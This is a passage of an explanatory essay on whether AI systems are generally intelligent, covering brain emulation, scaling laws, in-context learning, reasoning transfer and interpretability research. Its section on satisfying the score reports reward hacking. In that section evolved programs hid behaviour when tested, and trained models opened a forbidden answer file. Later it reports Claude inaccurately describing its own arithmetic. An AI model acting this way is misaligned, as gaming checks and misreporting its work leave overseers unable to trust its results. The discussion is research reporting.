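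A more ambitious approach starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fruit fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons. Their model was simple, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and the strength of each connection was the number of synapses multiplied by a constant. But when the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. This is evidence that wiring matters, though Mineault notes that it determines more in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where learning has a larger role.

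In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The original scan did not include the rest of the fly's body, so Eon linked the brain's signals to ready-made patterns of movement, as Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports. The model's connections never change, so it can't form long-term memories. By September, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that many of these demonstrations relied on a flexible program trained on top of the connectome, and that the connectome itself had little to do with the result.

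Simulations of larger brains are less faithful still. Dueweke (2025) describes one of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show it, and they gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

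The final goal is whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces a brain in enough detail to behave as the original would. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into scanning a particular brain and working out how the scanned parts function. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain, and the best attempt covered half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons. Computing power is a lesser obstacle. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, which a large AI company could easily afford.

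A working emulation of a human brain would remove the ambiguity in premise 1, because the machine would be a network of the same kind as the brain. It would also be generally intelligent, even if nobody understood why. Schons guesses that the first emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. Engineers will probably find out how capable less brain-like networks can become long before then.

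## How did one network come to do many tasks?

MuZero needed a separately trained network for each game. In 2020 OpenAI had a single network that could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do simple sums with the same weights. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, a task that sounds about as narrow as playing chess.

### Why predicting text trains many skills

A language model reads text as tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

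L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with the sum running from i = 1 to n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a training text, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the model had given every token a probability of 1. Backpropagation computes the gradients that gradient descent uses to lower the loss.

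Suppose the text is "A box holds 12 eggs, so three boxes hold 36 eggs", and the model has read as far as "three boxes hold". The grammar suggests that a number comes next. A model that can't do arithmetic might spread its probability evenly over fifty numbers, so 36 gets 0.02 and adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. A model that can multiply might give 36 a probability of 0.95, which adds only about 0.05. The same applies to facts. After "The capital of Australia is", a model that relies on which words often appear near "Australia" may well give Sydney a higher probability than Canberra, which increases its loss. Nobody has to label one sentence as arithmetic and the other as geography, because the same loss covers both.

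*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes how a model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls during this kind of training. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings it down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7, and most of what a good model still has to learn to match them is rare and difficult. If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that doesn't understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". That guess adds one bit to the loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Keeping track of who is alive in a story lowers the average loss by even less. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model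 can only eliminate them by learning something like reasoning.

This is a good argument that a perfect predictor of text would need a great many skills, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. The universal approximation theorem has the same limitation. Branwen says the argument was unconvincing for years, until GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. Before then, it seemed possible that the necessary text didn't exist, or that a model might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason.

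### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without any further training. They put a description of the task in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and added no examples, one, or as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. With many examples, it matched or beat the best systems trained specially for the test. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. It struggled with other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

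Researchers call this in-context learning, and it weakened an older argument against neural networks. Critics had cited the networks' poor performance with few examples as evidence that human learning relies on more than recognising patterns (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or only recognised old ones. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model infers which concept the examples have in common:

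p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt), over every concept c

If a prompt pairs 3 with 6, the rule could be "double it" or "add three". If it then pairs 5 with 10, only doubling fits, so the model should pair 4 with 8. A model needs this sort of inference to predict ordinary documents, because a document that starts as a recipe usually continues as one. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents with this kind of consistency, and in-context learning appeared without anyone designing for it.

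On this account, GPT-3 was partly recognising old tasks, since it can only infer concepts it learned in training. But people also learn a card game faster if they already know what a trump is. How general this makes a system depends on how many concepts it has and how freely it can combine them.

### Gato

DeepMind tried the same method beyond text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted everything into a sequence of tokens, so choosing a move in a game was the same kind of operation for Gato as choosing the next word. A picture became a series of small patches, a button press became a whole number, and the force on a robot's joint became one of 1,024 levels. Training used the loss given above, but counted only the predictions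 of text and actions.

Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is expert performance. However, it learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs, so DeepMind had to build the narrow systems first. Sharing weights across tasks also hurt performance. Gato reached the level of an average person in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so in 44. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better, but they kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

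To find out whether training on many tasks helped with new ones, the researchers trained a smaller version of the network without any data from four tasks. They then fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations of each, because a useful demonstration was too long to fit in the prompt.

- Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart went best after training on all the other data. Training on text and pictures alone gave no benefit.
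- A simulated robot assembly task also went best after training on everything, but text and pictures alone made the results worse than no earlier training at all.
- Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world benefited from text and pictures, perhaps because its scenes look fairly natural.
- The Atari game *Boxing* gained nothing. A network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, possibly because the game looks so different from everything else.

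Transfer to a closely related task worked much better. Gato's training data included a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", which seems right. One network could hold hundreds of skills, but most of them did little to improve the others. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still names working across diverse and unfamiliar environments as a central challenge for such agents.

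### What more computing buys

Text models improved with size in a surprisingly regular way. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them and fitted the results with a formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and tokens, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

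The constants that Hoffmann's team originally published for the formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
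| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take about a hundred times as much computing and bring this down to 1.8862. That means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, a small improvement for a hundredfold increase in computing unless Branwen is right about the last bits.

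The original fit also implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with the team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three ways of counting a model's weights. The value of E is less certain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) estimates it at 1.89 to 1.91 from the same data, which would make a loss of 1.8862 impossible for a model of any size.

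Whatever its constants, the formula predicts only the average loss over all kinds of text, not what a model will be able to do. Branwen describes a bolder claim, the strong scaling hypothesis, that once engineers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. In a weaker version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, and each part will need a lot of computing.

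Supporters of the strong version often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes much the same argument as Clune but emphasizes computing power. He argues that programs built on researchers' own knowledge do well at first but then stall, and a simpler method that makes better use of faster computers overtakes them. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, where the winning methods were search and learning. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

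The history is convincing, but it is about general methods, and a general method can produce very narrow systems, as AlphaZero did.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton granted that language models use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of building in human knowledge and losing to a more general method. Sutton also objects that predicting text is not a real goal, since it changes nothing in the world, and that a model in use gets no feedback on what it should have said. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that people who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. That pattern comes from a handful of cases,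 so it is a reason to be suspicious of Patel's proposal but not proof that it would fail.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Brown and colleagues found that most abilities improved smoothly, as loss did, but some seemed to jump. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got about 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent abilities. If these jumps are real, nobody can predict what the next model will do by extrapolating from the last.

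In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but a score that gave credit for each digit would have risen steadily. When Schaeffer's team rescored several tests in this way, the curves became smooth.

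This explains many of the jumps, and probably most of them, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change inside the network. Branwen suggests that a model may memorise individual sums at first, then switch to a general method of adding once that becomes the more compact way to predict them. The scoring also matters less to someone who needs the whole answer, since an invoice total with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. The smooth measure is clearly better for forecasting, though, if someone thinks of it in advance.

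### Learning from answers that a program can check

Predicting text teaches a model to write what people would have written, mistakes included. Since about 2024, AI companies have added a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests, and writes out its reasoning and an answer several times. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with GRPO, the method compared with evolution strategies on Countdown. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts these rewards into Z scores, as evolution strategies do, but here the answers vary instead of the weights. If two attempts out of eight are right, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and gradient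 descent uses these scores to adjust the model. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training encourages any way of writing that tends to lead to a correct one, including checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. Longer reasoning also helps because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing down intermediate results gives it more steps to work with. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its models improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME during this kind of training, while its answers grew longer.

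This partly provides the learning from experience that Sutton wants. It also shares AlphaZero's main restriction, the need for a reliable evaluator. Mathematics and programming have one, but most other work doesn't. A lot therefore depends on whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to other tasks.

### Does the training carry over?

The results so far are mixed, even on whether mathematics is a good subject to train on. Yang and colleagues trained small models on one of six subjects at a time and tested them on the others. Training on questions about tables improved performance on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that transferred least, and training on a mixture of subjects beat training on any single one on every test. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds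 for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, mathematics was the best subject to train on and improved results on every other subject. Nine of the twelve pairings of training subject and test subject showed a gain, but training on database queries slightly worsened results on mathematics.

Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a model with seven billion weights only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The model's original training text contained plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles probably taught it to use what it already knew in longer chains of steps, rather than teaching it the subject.

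*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) supports this reading. Models trained on artificial tasks improved on mathematics tests, and their written reasoning suggested that they had carried over a tendency to work out a problem's structure before starting. They still needed training on mathematics to carry out the steps accurately.

The training method also seems to matter. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to false theorems. Training them to imitate worked examples barely changed their score on school mathematics problems, which went from 83% to 82%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 88%.

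These experiments used fairly small models, and nearly all the tests had answers that a program could check. They are decent evidence that training on one kind of reasoning helps with others, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps with tasks like negotiating a contract or running a kitchen.

### One general ability or a great many narrow ones?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think that language models only have a huge number of narrow skills, and that they seem general in the way that a person with a big enough phrasebook seems fluent.

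Psychologists have a method that seems to address this. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, g, underlies performance on all of them. One common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

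The common factor is even stronger among models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. Some of that is because newer models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation and closely followed release dates. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

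Other analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three. Krakauer suspects that the common factor is weakening as companies build models specialised in reasoning. It accounted for only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released since September 2024, but there were just four such models, so this could easily be chance. Zhu found that three factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than its average score on the others did, but the average predicted better under a different kind of statistical model.

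The research group Epoch AI summarises each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. But the formula assumes a single dimension from the start, as Zhu points out, so the existence of the index is not evidence that there is only one.

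A common factor is useful for predicting scores. In Zhu's data, a model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores on the work-related ones. But a common factor is much weaker evidence of a single ability inside the model. Krakauer draws this distinction between a statistical pattern and a cause, and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the point against Spearman in 1916. If there were 10,000 unrelated skills and each benchmark tested a random 500 of them, an old model with 3,000 of the skills would score about 30% on every benchmark, and a new model with 6,000 would score about 60%. The scores would rise and fall together almost perfectly, even though no general ability existed. Companies that add data on every subject at once would produce this pattern.

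Factor analysis also detects only differences between models, so a strong common factor can appear even among systems as narrow as pocket calculators. If no model can improve with months of practice on the job, that shared failure adds no variation and doesn't weaken the common factor.

Transfer experiments are better evidence, because if a model had only unrelated skills, we would have no reason to expect training on logic puzzles to improve its mathematics. They suggest that language models have some general habits of reasoning and a very large number of narrower skills that those habits depend on. Gato's failure at *Boxing* illustrates what can happen when the narrower skills are missing. The strongest evidence for one general ability would be success on tasks that resemble nothing in the training data, which Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure.

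## Does it matter that people cannot explain how these systems work?

People mostly can't understand a language model's inner workings, so they can't check directly whether it has one general ability or thousands of unrelated ones. Some sceptics conclude that nobody can build general intelligence without a theory of it. Others conclude that a machine nobody understands can't be called general, because it may score well for the wrong reasons. A more practical worry is that search and training produce whatever scores well, which may not be what the engineers wanted.

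### Must a theory come first?

In *Creative Blocks* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch argues that engineers can't build general intelligence without understanding how it works. He compares hoping to do so to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if builders make them tall enough. On this view, the core of general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. Engineers usually specify a program by the outputs it should give, but nobody can list new explanations in advance, because anyone who could write the list would already have them. Engineers therefore can't produce this ability by adjusting a program until it behaves correctly.

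Deutsch is right that some good answers can't be listed in advance. No examiner in 1900 could have put general relativity in the answer key. But an evaluator can often recognise such an answer once someone produces it, as a proof checker can verify the first proof of a theorem. Evolution is also a difficult case for his argument, because it produced human minds without any theory. In *Robust-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein describe evolution as a blind fitting process and ask whether brains learn to perceive and act by similar brute force.

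Engineers have often built useful things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox decades before the germ theory of disease. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares language models to early steam engines. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram describes a similar gap between what engineers can do with neural networks and how well anyone understands why they work.

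These cases show that theory does not have to come first. But the inventors had a clear measure of success, since mine owners could weigh the coal and measure the water, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. Engineers also learned things from theory that they could not have learned by tinkering. Carnot's work led to the rule that an engine of any design can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a language model will be able to do.

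*Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His claim has some merit. Newcomen built his steam engine without a theory of heat, but he could explain what every valve was for, and nobody can do that for most of the parts of a language model. Drugs are a closer parallel. Doctors relied on trials when prescribing aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out how it relieves pain.

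### Good scores for bad reasons

Trials can mislead when a network has learned one of the shortcuts that Mitchell describes. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from New York's Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. On new images from the same two sources, the network scored 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every image with pneumonia above every image without it. On images from a hospital system in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

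The researchers found that a network could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking for signs of disease, would have scored 0.861. The network could therefore get much of its original score by recognising the hospital.

Adversarial examples expose a related weakness. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) described a simple way to make them:

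x_new = x + ε × sign(∂E/∂x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, E is the network's error, and ε is a small number. The method uses the same kind of gradient as training, but it changes the picture instead of the weights, and does so to increase the error. Goodfellow's team started with a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for a person to notice, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

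Tiny changes to a picture can have large effects because they add up. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing each input by ε can shift the unit's total by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, although each input contributes only 0.00007 on average.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that neural networks can learn useful patterns that people cannot see. They altered photographs so that one network would misclassify them, then labeled each with that network's wrong answer. To a person, nearly every label was a mistake. A new network trained on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible changes therefore contained patterns that also help identify what ordinary photographs show.

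Even superhuman programs can have weaknesses of this kind. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program built along the lines of AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, mainly because KataGo failed to detect threats to large rings of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.

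This is a good reason to distrust a high score on familiar cases, but it doesn't rule out crediting a black box with generality. Zech's team found the shortcut by testing the network at another hospital, without examining its internal workings. People also judge each other's understanding without examining each other's brains. But someone has to think of a test on which the shortcut would fail, and nobody thought to attack KataGo's rings of stones until a program had found the weakness.

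For some work, it doesn't matter how the machine got its answer. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. OpenAI's refutation came with a formal proof that the proof-checking program Lean had verified, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A proof is correct or incorrect whatever produced it. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* that it would have been much better if a human who could explain the reasoning had made the discovery, because the thought process is often more valuable than the solution. The lack of such an explanation is a loss for mathematicians, but not a reason to doubt the result. Where no program can check the answer, Quanta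 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is probably right that the science is far from settled.

### Satisfying the score instead of the intention

Besides shortcuts, which get the right answers in the wrong way, search can find answers that score well but are wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects examples from dozens of researchers. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move fast, and some grew tall and fell over, because falling counted as speed. Robert Feldt evolved a system to brake landing aircraft as gently as possible. Some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and registered as zero. They received a perfect score, although the force would have destroyed the plane.

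Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-up only at random, so some passed the test by luck and then multiplied.

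Training by gradient descent has the same problem. In 2016 OpenAI trained a network to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a more recent example. Researchers at Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally, gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time.

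Being unable to explain a system matters more as its range of tasks grows. If a system passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests suggest a rate below 0.1%. But that holds only for cases like those tested. An engineer can list most of the loads that a steel bracket will meet, whereas people will give a general system tasks that no tester imagined. A broader system also has more ways to score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model that can open files can copy the test answers, while the racing boat could only steer.

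Goodfire tried to solve this by rewarding the method as well as the answer. Its researchers used a probe, a small separate model that learns to recognise a concept from a network's internal activity, to detect and penalise cheating. This sharply reduced cheating, but they had tested it only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest. Because the probe is part of the score, training might also produce kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise. Anyone who relies on this method needs to know what the probe misses, and that requires understanding more of the network.

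### What researchers have read inside networks

The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. Neel Nanda and colleagues described it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation, using the identity

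cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), with w = 2πk/113

for about five different whole numbers k. For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct. A wrong answer may come close to 1 for one value of k but not for all five, so the total is highest for the right answer.

Nanda's team worked this out by breaking the network's weights and activity into waves of different frequencies. Their formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the frequencies outside the formula did not harm its performance. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and only much later got new ones right, as Branwen suspected language models might do with arithmetic. Measurements inside the network showed the rotation method developing steadily before its score on new sums jumped. Larger networks contain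 similar shapes. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes networks that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the world inside a language model. They trained the model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only about 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. Probes of its internal activity identified whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

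A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board. The network's predictions then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could produce it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the network had only memorised common sequences of moves. But the experiment only located the board within the network and did not explain how the network updates it or chooses legal moves.

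*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) attempts the harder job of tracing the steps by which a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model. It represents the activity of those parts with 30 million "features", few of them active at once. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced the next word. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

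A prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas before those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model had used the state as an intermediate step. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another calculated its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right.

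The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out much of what happened. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* calls the resulting view of Claude partial but extraordinary. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) contends that years of such work have provided no insight into how AI behaves. That seems unfair to the Dallas experiment, in which the researchers predicted what the model would do after a change. The critics have a better case against sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for extracting features. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, and *Methodological disaster zone* notes that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

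### Are the neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to these substitutes because single neurons, the units inside a network, seemed impossible to interpret. A 2020 paper drew attention to a neuron in Google's 2014 image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones because those concepts rarely occur together.

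In October 2026, Cammarata rejected that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata thinks most such mixtures arise when a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

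The essay also describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but *I Can See Everything* points out that these figures are not comparable. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's new look at GPT-2 XL, in which about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even so, the tools and the standard changed between the two studies. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

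Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more directly on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the passages used for comparison were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

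Other teams have found support for reading neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

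Scale remains an obstacle to explaining these systems. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 had no explanation, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would be at work on every token.

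Researchers could know what each neuron does and still not know what the neurons do together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. That estimate could be right even if 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Cammarata's findings make the "black box" label less apt, but they do not yet show whether a model's skills come from one general ability.

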